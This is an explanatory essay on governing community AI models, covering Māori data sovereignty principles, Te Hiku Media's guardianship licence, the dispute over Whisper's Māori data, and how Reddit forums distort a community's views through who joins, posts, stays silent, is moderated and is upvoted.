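- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern throughout the data's life, including later uses.

CARE is a companion to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) explains that FAIR is about making data technically reusable, whereas CARE is about who has authority over it and who benefits.

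OCAP is stricter than CARE about where data is stored. A university could keep recordings on its own servers, consult the people concerned and plausibly claim to follow CARE, but it wouldn't meet OCAP's possession principle. That principle is hard to follow. Azin and colleagues developed their list of knowledge topics with Inuit partners and aligned it with OCAP, but they processed documents partly through a commercial extraction service. The risk was small because all 417 documents were already public, but the same arrangement would be a poor choice for unpublished interviews with elders.

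### Requirements for each part of a model

Suppose an iwi and a builder plan a chatbot that explains the iwi's positions on land and water. OCAP gives a fairly concrete list for this project.

| Part | Ownership | Control | Access | Possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The iwi owns the collection, and speakers keep rights in their own words | A body the iwi chooses approves each source | Members can read and hear it | The iwi keeps the master copy |
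| Parameters | The contract gives the iwi whatever fine-tuning adds | The body decides who may copy or retrain them | The iwi can test the model at any time | The iwi holds the files |
| Hosting | The iwi owns the server or can end the rental | The body can switch the model off | Iwi staff have administrator rights | The server is on iwi premises or with a host the iwi chose |
| Outputs | The builder claims no rights in the answers | The body lists subjects the model must decline | The iwi can read a log without users' names | The log stays on the iwi's server |
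| Later models | Models trained on the corpus or the answers also belong to the iwi | Each new training run needs fresh approval | The iwi tries each version before release | The builder deletes its copies when the project ends |

CARE adds duties that a project could neglect even if the iwi held every file. Collective benefit means the corpus should also serve the iwi's schools and archives, and any income from the model's answers or from later models should go to a fund the iwi controls. To respect the iwi's authority, the contract should name the body that decides on the corpus, parameters and hosting, and describe how members can challenge it. Responsibility requires the builder to report errors in the outputs and train iwi members to host and retrain the model, because an iwi that owns parameters none of its members can use still depends on the builder. Under ethics, the parties would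 consider harm to future generations, for instance by keeping the locations of burial sites out of the corpus.

The base model is the biggest gap in this arrangement. An iwi can own the parameters that fine-tuning adds, but they are useless without the base model, which belongs to someone else. Its developer may also have trained it on Māori text without asking. The iwi can at least keep a copy if the base model is downloadable, but can't meet the possession requirement if it's available only through a company's servers. A builder who calls such a model "sovereign" should therefore say which parts the word covers.

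Hosting has a similar complication. In May 2026, RNZ reported on Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network that Te Kāhui Raraunga designed for iwi, smaller kin groups and other Māori organizations. It encrypts the data, and only the group that submitted it has the keys. This protects a stored corpus well, but a computer generally has to decrypt a model's parameters to run it, so whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. An iwi that wants to keep a model private needs to control the computer as well as the keys.

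### How Te Hiku Media gathered speech

Te Hiku Media, a charity in the far north of New Zealand, has put many of these ideas into practice. It began in 1990 as a Māori-language radio station, belongs to five iwi, and aims to spread the Māori unique to their homelands. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku's account of its own work, describes a meeting in May 2013 at which elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that began the station's move into digital work. The elders had thus settled the organization's purpose years before its staff trained a speech model.

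By 2017 staff had digitised thousands of hours of recordings and found that transcribing them by hand was very slow. ITU puts the audio from native speakers at 3,500 hours. Chief executive Peter-Lucas Jones says staff had spent years interviewing elderly people about "every river, plant, beach". To train a computer to transcribe the archive, staff needed many short recordings matched with text, so they built an app that let people record phrases.

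MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totaling 310 hours, or about seven minutes per person. Te Hiku told contributors that they would still own the audio and that it would act as guardian. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist on the project, thought only a Māori organization could have collected so much. Nobody tested that, but Te Hiku's nearly three decades of broadcasting must have helped.

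The team trained an open-source Mozilla Foundation model on the recordings. Its speech recognition system now reaches 92% accuracy in Māori and 82% in bilingual speech, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Maori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026).

### What the guardianship licence allows

Te Hiku releases its work under a Kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, licence, under which it looks after the data without owning it. Outsiders can ask to use the data or the tools, and Te Hiku decides according to tikanga, or Māori custom. Any benefit must go back to the people the data came from, and Te Hiku reinvests it in its mission.

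A separate version covers Papa Reo, a service that lets other people's software use Te Hiku's speech tools. Kukutai lists the forbidden uses: surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access. ITU reports that Te Hiku's partnerships also exclude discrimination and human rights violations.

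Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* also covers recordings that users send in for processing. Whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and can choose whether to let Te Hiku use it to improve the tools. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* points out that Google's terms, by contrast, give Google the right to create derivative works from what people upload. Builders of community language models should copy Te Hiku's rule, because the questions that members type into a chatbot soon form a second corpus, often more private than the first.

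The licence leaves much to Te Hiku's judgement. A researcher can't tell from the text whether a project agrees with tikanga, and has to ask a small team that can't answer everyone. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) states that requests from Indigenous communities and their supporters come first. That discretion is probably worth the inconvenience to outsiders, because others have often taken Māori knowledge and a fixed list of permitted uses would soon be out of date.

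### Why Te Hiku turned companies down

Jones says in Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that Te Hiku refused several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. He argues that the communities the data came from should decide whether anyone uses it and for what, and that it is up to Māori whether Apple's Siri speaks their language. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, adds that corporations would profit from knowledge that families had handed down for centuries, then charge those families for services built on it.

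Soon after Te Hiku launched its app, an American translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku's team regarded this as data theft, which seems too strong a term for a request that people could refuse. The better objection is that the company approached speakers one at a time for something all Māori have a stake in, like the developer who buys a congregation's posts for $50 each.

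The refusals kept Te Hiku's archive out of commercial products, but not the Māori language. IEEE Spectrum reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all write fluent standard Māori, which they learned from material their developers scraped without permission. A people that refuses to sell its data may therefore go unpaid while companies sell products that use its language. It does keep its best material, though, and can use it to build something outsiders can't.

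### The criticism of Whisper

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. This included 1,381 hours of Māori, which was 0.2% of the total but more than four times as much as Te Hiku's app collected in its first ten days.

Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) gave Te Hiku's response in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. According to the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, they had at first been excited about fine-tuning Whisper to handle Māori and English together. But after seeing Whisper's Māori, they wondered where OpenAI had got the audio. It also included 338 hours of Hawaiian. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted their main questions: who gave OpenAI access to Indigenous data, and who gave it the right to make a derived work and then open-source it?

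OpenAI didn't name the sources in its paper. The critics inferred that OpenAI had scraped the audio, which is a safe inference because OpenAI said it came from the web. It is much less clear whether the scraping was unlawful. OpenAI didn't respond to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's request for comment.

The criticism also applies to open release. Because OpenAI published the model, any company could build a Māori product on it, and those with the most engineers and computers could do so fastest. Māori developers could also use it, but the critics argue that non-Indigenous companies gain more from such releases. That seems right for a commercial product, though a small language school might benefit just as much.

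In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used and retraining the transcription model Whisper without it. Another user replied that the version in question handled only English, so the request did not apply to it. Removing the Māori data would respect the objection but take a transcription tool away from speakers who find it useful, so Māori should be the ones to choose between removal and some form of licence.

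### A voice for Waikato-Maniapoto

At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for one Māori dialect, Waikato-Maniapoto. Keegan told 1News' *What is real?* (2025) that other AI tools may have a generic "pan-Māori" voice, but dialects differ even in common words. For example, the word for ancestor is *tupuna* in some regions and *tipuna* in others.

Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, agreed to be the speaker. Katipa read from books for 4.5 hours and then recorded a list of words and sentences that a Māori linguist had chosen to include very rare words. The final recordings came to 7 hours and 45 minutes. Eng tried three open-source systems and chose Piper, which had the best results and can run offline on a local machine. The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. When 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, heard real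 and synthetic clips, they told the two apart 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Under ordinary intellectual property law, the voice belongs to Katipa. Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because Katipa inherited it from her ancestors and has to protect it for her grandchildren. The team therefore didn't release the model. In May 2026 Keegan was discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi (Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa) and said it should rest with them "rather than the university". Brown and colleagues, who include Keegan, likewise argue that universities can support Māori data sovereignty but can never claim to possess it.

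Money and computing power still came from outside the iwi. Google gave an unconditional grant that helped pay Katipa fairly, and Catalyst IT, a company in Wellington, donated hosting and computing power for a year. The iwi will need a plan for after that year, because their guardianship would mean little if they couldn't pay for a server.

Google chose the Māori Language Commission, a public body, as the first guardian of the word list behind a new Google Maps voice for Māori place names, according to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*. Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) reports that a wider group will take over in the long term. A national body is a sensible first choice for place names from across the country. But guardianship of a word list covers much less than guardianship of a model, and Google still runs the voice.

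### What carries over from speech to values

The Waikato-Maniapoto voice reads out text that a user supplies, while a community language model also generates the text, which may express views on subjects such as mining or marriage. Several parts of the speech projects still apply to a language model: the elders' early decision about purpose, consent from named speakers, local hosting, signed agreements with users, and the choice of a single dialect over a national average.

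A language model's values are harder to test than a synthetic voice. In Māori, *keke* means cake and *kēkē* means armpit, so a fluent listener can tell at once when the voice gets a vowel wrong. No listener can settle what an iwi thinks about a mine in the same way. Katipa's consent is enough for a voice, but a model that states an iwi's position needs the iwi's authorization.

Keegan hopes to build language models in the same way, with separate models for Maniapoto and Tūhoe instead of one for all Māori. IEEE Spectrum suggests that the infrastructure for this already exists. The governance and much of the software do, but there is too little text. At 150 words a minute, the voice recordings would contain about 70,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. Even Te Hiku's 3,500 hours would come to about 32 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens.

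*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, investigates whether Māori-controlled models are practical. Its research team estimated that one high-end processor cost $25,000–30,000, so the 16,000 in Meta's cluster would come to at least $400 million. The team therefore fine-tuned existing models, mostly on consumer graphics cards at its campus so that the data stayed in New Zealand. A compressed Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters needed only 5–6 gigabytes of graphics memory to run and 13–14 to train, so an iwi could keep a model of that size in an office.

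The early results were poor. GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on Māori sentences, produced strings of repeated phrases. The T5 model dropped the letters with long-vowel marks and wrote *tngata* for *tāngata* ("people"). A fine-tuned Llama 2 began an answer about the benefits of school and then kept repeating the word *momo*. These models were old and mostly small, and much of the training data for Llama 2 was machine-translated, so the failures are weak evidence about what a builder could do now.

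The team used Māori Wikipedia articles, parliamentary debates, theses, government documents from a web crawl, and FLEURS, a public dataset from Google. FLEURS is one of the two projects whose sources Mahelona and colleagues questioned. The report's list also still contained a query about the origin of a Māori translation of the Bible. If researchers committed to data sovereignty have trouble tracing their sources, other builders will too, so they should record each text's origin on the day they collect it. New Zealand's universities don't know how much Māori data they hold, as Brown and colleagues point out, and iwi can't govern recordings that nobody can find.

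### Family, hapū, iwi or all Māori

Māori make decisions at several levels. A whānau is an extended family, a hapū is a larger kin group or clan, and an iwi usually contains many hapū. Taiuru (2021), in *Kaitiakitanga Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, adapted Te Hiku's licence into separate versions for whānau, hapū, iwi, marae (communal meeting places) and Māori organizations. Taiuru did this because no single body represents all Māori. Iwi are independent of one another, as are their hapū and marae, and most iwi don't elect their representatives.

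Guardianship by three iwi therefore doesn't settle everything. Ngāti Tiipa is one of 33 iwi and hapū in the Waikato confederation, according to Tikanga in Technology, a research programme that has examined data privacy from the hapū's perspective. A central Waikato body could approve a voice model while Ngāti Tiipa objected to the use of its own stories. An audiovisual archive's framework, published by Scoop, is more flexible. The guardian of a recording may be a person, a family, a hapū, an iwi or a legal entity such as a trust board, and the archive treats guardians as equals of depositors and copyright holders.

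Brown and colleagues ask for Māori authority "at appropriate scales" but don't specify which scales are appropriate. A workable rule is to ask permission from the group that each piece of material belongs to, and then from the group whose name the model will carry. For the land and water chatbot, the iwi's governing body would approve the project and the published positions. A hapū would decide about its own account of a battle, and a family about its genealogy. A new collection could record whether each text belongs to an iwi, hapū or family, alongside the text's source.

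This rule lets more people refuse. If one family objects, the builder can leave out the disputed material and continue, so the objection doesn't stop the whole project. Collective authority can also harm individuals. One of Taiuru's principles holds that collective rights will sometimes prevail over individual rights, including privacy. That is reasonable for a genealogy that hundreds of relatives share, but it would be wrong to let a family use the principle to suppress a woman's account of violence at home. The builder should give her the final say over whether her words enter the corpus.

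### Members who live elsewhere or never enrolled

Most members of the Far North iwi (84%) live outside the region, and Te Hiku put its archive online partly for them. It recorded mainly elders and other highly proficient speakers, which was the right choice for preserving a dialect, but the archive would be a bad sample for a model of what members think. A nurse renting in Auckland may care about rents as well as the river back home, and interviews with elders in Kaitaia will contain little about rents.

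Official records don't settle who belongs to a community either. Kukutai notes that New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly one-third of Māori, and the statistics office had to add many people from other government data. Most Māori record at least one tribal affiliation in the census, but that doesn't put them on an iwi's own register, and some don't know which iwi they descend from.

Taiuru holds that people need some whakapapa, however little, to be Māori, and rejects rules about "blood quantum", the fraction of a person's ancestry. A builder could follow this by accepting people whose relatives vouch for them, whether or not they are enrolled. The iwi should make that decision, since a builder who invents a membership rule takes over part of the iwi's self-government. Members who live far away also need a practical way to take part, such as online meetings in the evening. Someone who doesn't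 know their iwi might contribute through an urban Māori organization, but the model should then carry that organization's name.

### The conflict with open release

Many AI researchers think publishing data and parameters is good practice because others can check the work and build on it. Te Hiku replies that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so open release would mostly help others and amount to a new colonisation. Critics could fairly point out that Te Hiku started from Mozilla's open model and Keegan's team used open-source software throughout, yet neither released everything it made.

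The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the University of Waikato team can share code and methods while the iwi keeps the recordings and parameters. The team has already published its file-conversion tools openly, and these contain no recordings of anyone's ancestors. This arrangement is compatible with FAIR, which, as Brown and colleagues stress, requires clear conditions of access rather than openness. Outside researchers can still test a closed model if the iwi lets them send it questions.

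If a model is closed, independent researchers can't examine its parameters, and a small hapū elsewhere can't download and adapt it. Keegan has offered to help other iwi do the same with their own dialects. That would partly help groups like the hapū, but it depends on his time. Starting closed is still safer, because an iwi can open the model later but can't reliably recall it once it's open.

### Whether a licence can stop scraping

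A licence works best against people who need something from the licensor. If a company signs the Papa Reo agreement and then uses the service for surveillance, it has broken a contract, and Te Hiku can cut off its access and sue. But Te Hiku has no contract to enforce against a company that simply copies Māori radio programmes from the web. That company may have infringed copyright, though the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in 2023 that the law on scraping for AI was a grey area. If a court decides that training needs no permission, the terms of a copyright licence are of little help.

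Collective claims are even weaker. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. In the United States, federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations, but Michael Running Wolf, founder of the non-profit Indigenous in AI, says their sovereignty stops at their borders. Companies outside those borders have no legal duty to pay communities or give them access to the data.

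Some groups rely on persuasion. Communities can attach Traditional Knowledge labels to material in public archives to state who may use it and how. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in northeastern North America, have labeled wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, but they help institutions that want to behave well. Azin and colleagues mention the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which demanded that AI repositories delete data someone had extracted without permission. This can work only if the project finds out about the copying.

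Possession therefore protects a corpus better than a licence does. An archive kept off the public web and behind a login is much harder to scrape, but every restriction also makes it harder for a grandchild in Sydney to listen. An outsider can also imitate a chatbot by asking it thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. Named accounts, limits on the number of questions and a signed agreement not to build corpora make this slower and easier to detect, but can't fully prevent it.

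### Whether other groups should borrow the principles

Other groups have reason to want this kind of control. Kukutai observes that individual data rights have limits when technology companies can draw conclusions about whole groups. This is as true of Catholics or deaf people as of Māori. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) apply the idea to disabled people in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*. They propose judging assistive technology both by whether it lets disabled users do things alone and by whether those users decide how they rely on it. They take the term "sovereignty" from Indigenous movements, citing OCAP and CARE, and write that they use it "with care" and don't mean to displace Indigenous political claims.

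Their caution is justified. If a fan forum, a trade union and the Havasupai all claim data sovereignty, a company can easily treat all three claims as the same kind of customer preference. The Havasupai would lose the most from being treated as stakeholders again instead of rights holders, because their claim rests on self-government that predates the United States.

Borrowing OCAP is also risky when the borrower is powerful. OCAP lets a people govern information about itself, which is a reasonable remedy for a people that outsiders have studied and ruled for generations. But a governing party could use the same rule to block a model trained on its critics' writing, and a church could use it to claim the stories of people who left. Many groups also have no body that could exercise control.

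Other groups can adopt the practical measures much more easily than the claim to sovereignty. A Baptist congregation could keep its own corpus, run its model on a computer in the church office and copy Te Hiku's rule about submitted recordings, using only ordinary contracts and its members' votes. Autistic people could form a data cooperative, which Running Wolf has suggested for Indigenous communities as a way to get paid and speed up research. Te Hiku has published a practical guide to writing one's own stewardship licence, so it evidently doesn't mind others learning from its method. A builder who adapts Te Hiku's licence for another group should credit Te Hiku and remove the passages about colonisation and tikanga, which describe a history the other group doesn't share.

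## Using an online forum as a stand-in for a community

Te Hiku Media had been broadcasting for nearly three decades before it trained a speech model on its archive. A builder who wants a model of American conservatives can collect years of posts from r/Conservative much faster, provided no one requires consent. The forum is then a proxy, an easily collected source that stands in for the group the builder wants to represent.

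The builder of a model trained on r/Conservative might claim that it writes the way people write on that forum, and could check this against posts held back from training. To claim that the model answers as American conservatives would, the builder would need evidence from outside the forum, because most American conservatives have never posted there.

Social media posts can badly misrepresent what a population thinks. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) describe the reaction to a racist photo of Virginia's governor that surfaced in 2019. Social media users condemned him and leading politicians demanded his resignation, but a poll found that most Virginians, and especially Black Virginians, leaned towards keeping him in office. A model trained on that week's posts to represent Black Virginians would probably have called for a resignation that most of them didn't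 want.

### How an even split turns into 86 to 14

An opinion must pass through several filters before it reaches a corpus. In an example with invented rates, 10,000 people are evenly split on a question, and anyone who posts about it does so once.

| Step | View A | View B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Join the forum (6% of A, 4% of B) | 300 | 200 | 60% |
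| Post on the question (40% of A, 20% of B) | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Get past the moderators (70% of both) | 84 | 28 | 75% |
| Reach the builder's minimum score (50% of A, 25% of B) | 42 | 7 | 86% |

No single step favours view A by more than two to one, but together the steps turn an even split into a lopsided one. Moderation removes 48 posts here but doesn't change the balance between the views, because it removes the same share of each. A filter distorts a corpus only to the extent that it depends on people's opinions or on something correlated with them, such as age.

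### Who joins

Reddit averaged 130.3 million daily visitors and 515.2 million weekly visitors in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026). These figures include people who aren't logged in, some of whom follow a link from a search engine, read one page and leave. So the number of people who might post is much smaller.

Only 50.7 million of Reddit's daily visitors, or 39%, are in the United States, according to *Reddit-Aktie bricht ein* (2026), a German report on the company's shares. A forum about American politics could therefore easily have many foreign posters.

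Reddit's American users are not representative of Americans either. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Democrats and people who lean Democratic are more likely than Republicans to use it. Conservatives who post there have chosen a platform where their opponents are probably the majority, so they might be unusual among conservatives.

A platform's membership can also change quickly. In the same survey, 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats said they used X, compared with 20% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats two years earlier. Reddit may soon change too, since it plans to test a version in some countries outside the United States that shows most content only to people who log in. A builder should therefore record each post's date and not assume that a forum's members in 2022 resemble its members now.

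### Who posts

According to a popular rule of thumb, 90% of people in an online community only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the content. Kim and Noh (2025) note in *Disproportionate Voices* that nobody has tested this rule rigorously. They measured inequality among people who do comment, using 260 million comments from 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news site, between 2008 and 2020.

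The most active 10% of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 14.99%. On average, a person in the top tenth wrote about 17 times as many comments as a person in the bottom half. These figures leave out news readers who never commented, so the inequality among all readers must be even greater.

The gap was widest under political news, grew with the popularity of the story, and spiked during presidential elections. A builder who collects a forum's busiest political threads, reasonably assuming that they matter most to members, may well be choosing the threads most dominated by a few people.

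Kim and Noh also found that frequent commenters were more likely to post insults and hate speech. A model trained on every comment would therefore sound angrier than the typical commenter. The exact shares will differ between Korean news sites and Reddit, but it would be surprising if users of a large political forum on Reddit contributed anywhere near equally.

Some forum posts don't come from members. One winter, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview. These looked like members' comments, and anyone who copied the forum that winter collected them too.

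### Who stays silent

People also hold back particular opinions. In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their view look even rarer and silences more people. She called this the spiral of silence.

Counting posts doesn't measure how often people stay silent, so Zhao and colleagues surveyed members of political forums on Reddit. They had GPT-4 propose 40 contentious topics for r/politics and r/worldnews, with a statement for each side. The researchers and members of the two forums cut the list to 30, and the team picked 11 at random, including abortion, military spending and drone warfare. To check that the topics fit the forums, the team mixed each one with four real controversies from the forum and asked members to spot the odd one out. Members chose the generated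 topic 18.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

For each topic, participants chose the statement they agreed with and estimated how far most members of the forum agreed with it. They then imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed that view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it from their main account. After exclusions, 439 responses remained, from 58 people across twelve forums.

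When participants thought they were in the minority, they stayed silent 72.1% of the time. On average across topics, they were about twice as likely to share a view they thought most members held. The gap was largest for affirmative action, where they were four times as likely. Drone warfare was the only topic on which they were more willing to post a view they thought was in the minority.

The 72.1% figure counts any rating of 4 or below as silence, including "neither likely nor unlikely", and is based on what people said they would do. Some "silent" opinions may still reach the forum through throwaway accounts, which are temporary and not linked to a user's usual name. Participants who would not comment from their main account preferred this option for eleven of the viewpoints. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 58 participants, but earlier studies of Facebook and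 Twitter found the same tendency.

In this theory, people stay silent because they believe the majority disagrees with them, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose 55% of a forum's members hold a view but think they are outnumbered, so they post half as often as the other 45%. Their view will make up only 38% of the posts. A builder who reads the corpus will conclude that they are a minority, and so will newcomers to the forum.

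### Liberal links on r/politics

Zhao and colleagues also directly compared the political leaning of a forum's content with that of its members. Every submission to r/politics must link to an article from an approved news outlet. For 50,000 submissions from 2022 and 2023, the researchers looked up the outlet's political leaning on a rating website. Of the links with a rating, 74.4% were to liberal outlets. In a separate survey of 218 active members, 58.6% described themselves as liberal.

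The gap of about 16 percentage points hides a larger difference in posting rates. Let $p$ be the share of members who are liberal, $s$ the share of links that are liberal, and $r$ the number of links that the average liberal posts for each one that the average other member posts. If every link has the same leaning as the person who posted it, then

$$s = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{s/(1-s)}{p/(1-p)} = \frac{0.744/0.256}{0.586/0.414} \approx 2.05.$$

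Liberal members would have to post about twice as many links per person as everyone else. With 218 respondents, sampling error alone means the true share of liberals could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 65%, which would put this ratio, $r$, between about 2.7 and 1.6.

The assumption about links is doubtful as well. A conservative may link to a liberal newspaper because it broke the story, or to complain about it. The list of approved outlets may lean one way, and 41% of the links had no rating. Some of the gap could therefore exist even if liberals and conservatives posted equally often. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from silence. But it does show that a model trained to share links as r/politics does would misrepresent the politics of the forum's members, let alone those of Americans who follow politics.

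### What moderators remove and votes raise

Moderators of the twelve forums in the survey removed between 16.0% (r/conspiracy) and 41.5% (r/changemyview) of submissions over 2022 and 2023, with a median of 31.9%. Many removals have nothing to do with opinions, since a submission may break a rule about format. But removals may also affect what people try to post. In forums with higher removal rates, members who thought they were in the minority were less willing to speak up, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues had expected. They suggest that users often blame a removal on the moderators' politics when the real reason was a rule.

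How a builder should treat removed posts depends on what the model is claimed to represent. A builder modeling how people write on r/changemyview should leave them out, because the rules are part of what makes the forum distinctive and its moderators are entitled to enforce them. But if the builder is using the forum to learn what a wider population thinks, each removed post is missing data.

Votes then determine which of the remaining posts people see, and often which ones a builder keeps. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, dropped everything with fewer than ten upvotes to remove low-quality text. Lin and Wei built each forum's "worldview" in *CommunityBench* from its 50 most upvoted posts. Upvoting is anonymous, so it should be easier than posting for people with minority views. Participants in the survey by Zhao and colleagues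 were willing to upvote 65.4% of the minority views they agreed with, compared with 83.0% of the majority views they agreed with. That gap is smaller than the one for posting, and it wasn't statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other differences.

The larger problem is that a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. If all members voted purely by agreement, a post that 30% of them supported would end up below zero. A filter with a minimum score of zero or higher would remove every post expressing that view, even if there were thousands. Real members don't always vote this way, but a builder who wants to keep disagreement in the corpus should sample posts regardless of score and remove spam some other way.

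### Do country forums match national surveys?

If the filters did little harm, the values expressed in a country's forum should roughly match those its people report in surveys. Borenstein and colleagues tested this using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes tradition, security, achievement and power. One classifier estimated whether a post was relevant to each value, and another estimated whether the post was for or against it. They averaged the results for each forum.

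For countries, they started from a survey that covered 49. They found suitable forums for 41 of these and enough posts in the national language for 32. They translated the posts into English and ranked the countries on each of ten values, once by forum and once by survey. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged −0.03 across the ten values. On average, then, a country's forum ranking on a value did not predict its survey ranking.

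Part of the failure may come from the measurement. When the relevance classifier ranked Reddit posts by how closely they related to a value, its rankings correlated at 0.51 with those of human judges, and translation added further errors. But averaging over hundreds or thousands of posts per country should remove most of the random error. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that the failure may also arise because Reddit users differ from survey respondents and because people online mostly react to one another. An average near zero could also include some values that match fairly well and others that correlate negatively, but this would be little help to a builder who can't tell in advance which values match.

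Forums for American states did better on the one value the researchers tested. States whose forums discussed tradition more tended to be more conservative (a correlation of 0.55) and more religious (0.63) in a survey. The forums therefore do reflect something about the states, but the researchers measured relevance, which shows what people discuss and not which side they take. By the same method, tradition was highly relevant on both r/religion and r/atheism, and posts on both were mostly against it. A state forum full of complaints about the local church would also score high on tradition.

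A forum named after a generation may not represent that generation's values. Posts on the Generation X forum were more favourable to achievement than posts on the Millennial one, but an earlier survey study had found that Millennials cared more about achievement than Generation X did. The surveyed people might have changed their minds since, but it is at least as likely that people who join a forum about their generation aren't typical of it.

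Borenstein and colleagues conclude that online behaviour shouldn't directly serve as a proxy for offline populations without further qualitative study. That seems right for a model named after a country, and their result puts the burden on the builder to show that the forum represents the country's population.

### What forums offer

A forum can still be a community in its own right, with norms that a model builder may want to preserve. Borenstein and colleagues found that forums with similar descriptions or overlapping users expressed more similar values than forums picked at random (0.81 against 0.64, where 1 means an identical profile). Values therefore vary systematically between forums, so a model trained on one forum has a definite pattern of values to learn.

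van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, shows what general models lose. People post to r/relationship_advice about their partners, strangers reply, and votes push some replies to the top. For 11,565 posts, van Nuenen compared the highest-voted substantial reply with advice from four models, one each from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top reply called this controlling behaviour, said she didn't need his permission to live her life, and told her to start making an exit plan. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano called her situation a "really challenging dynamic" and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and couples counselling. The models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as the forum did but told people to act much less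 often, a pattern Van Nuenen calls "recognition without authorization".

Van Nuenen counted words about leaving and words about staying, and calculated the share that were about leaving. This share was 0.58 for the top replies and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the replies favoured leaving, it was 0.87 for the top replies and 0.34 to 0.57 for the models. The second comparison overstates the difference a little, because van Nuenen chose those posts for their replies' language. But on 891 posts that all four models had independently classified as describing harm, the share was still higher for the top replies (0.64) than for the models (0.39).

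These were small, cheap models, and stronger ones might do better. Telling the models to answer as a commenter on the forum narrowed the gap between their answers and the forum's replies by 48% for hedging and 38% for recommendations to leave, but widened it by 77% for giving people permission to act. This is some support for fine-tuning on forum text, since a prompt alone didn't reproduce what the forum's replies do.

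Van Nuenen avoids saying that the forum is right. Its members hear one side of the story and can't check whether the poster has anywhere to go. Posts about controlling behaviour made up 28% of those on which the replies agreed most, but only 8% of all posts, so the agreement may partly reflect a familiar script. Voting also rewards bluntness and certainty, which makes the top reply more extreme than ordinary human advice. A model trained on top replies would fairly reflect what r/relationship_advice rewards, but that is a poor guide to what its members would say to a friend.

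Forums also contain things that people rarely tell an interviewer. A woman who wouldn't discuss her marriage with a pollster over the phone may describe it under a pseudonym or from a throwaway account. Builders who filter out new accounts to block spam will lose some of the most candid posts.

Surveys also miss people. A poll of 1,000 adults will include about two members of a group that makes up 0.2% of the population, while a forum for people with a rare illness may have thousands. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, says one advantage of social media posts is that they let researchers include people whom traditional methods underrepresent. For such a group, a forum may be the best evidence available, though it probably leaves out people who are too ill to type or who have recovered and left.

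### What reweighting can repair

The easiest distortion to repair is the extra influence that ordinary fine-tuning gives to prolific authors. If author $i$ wrote $T_i$ tokens, the builder can instead minimize

$$L_w = -\sum_i \frac{w_i}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p(x_{i,t} \mid x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,t-1}).$$

If every weight $w_i$ equals 1, each author has the same total influence. Someone who only ever posted a twelve-word joke then counts as much as a regular, which can make the model erratic, so capping the number of posts used from each author may work better. Both methods require the builder to know who wrote each post.

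A builder can also correct for differences between the forum's members and the wider group. Post-stratification divides people into categories, such as age groups, and weights each category by its share of the real population. Suppose half of a group is under 40, but 80% of the forum's posters are. Among posters, 70% of those under 40 support a proposal and 30% of the older ones do. Raw support is $0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 62\%$. Weighting the age groups equally lowers it to 50%.

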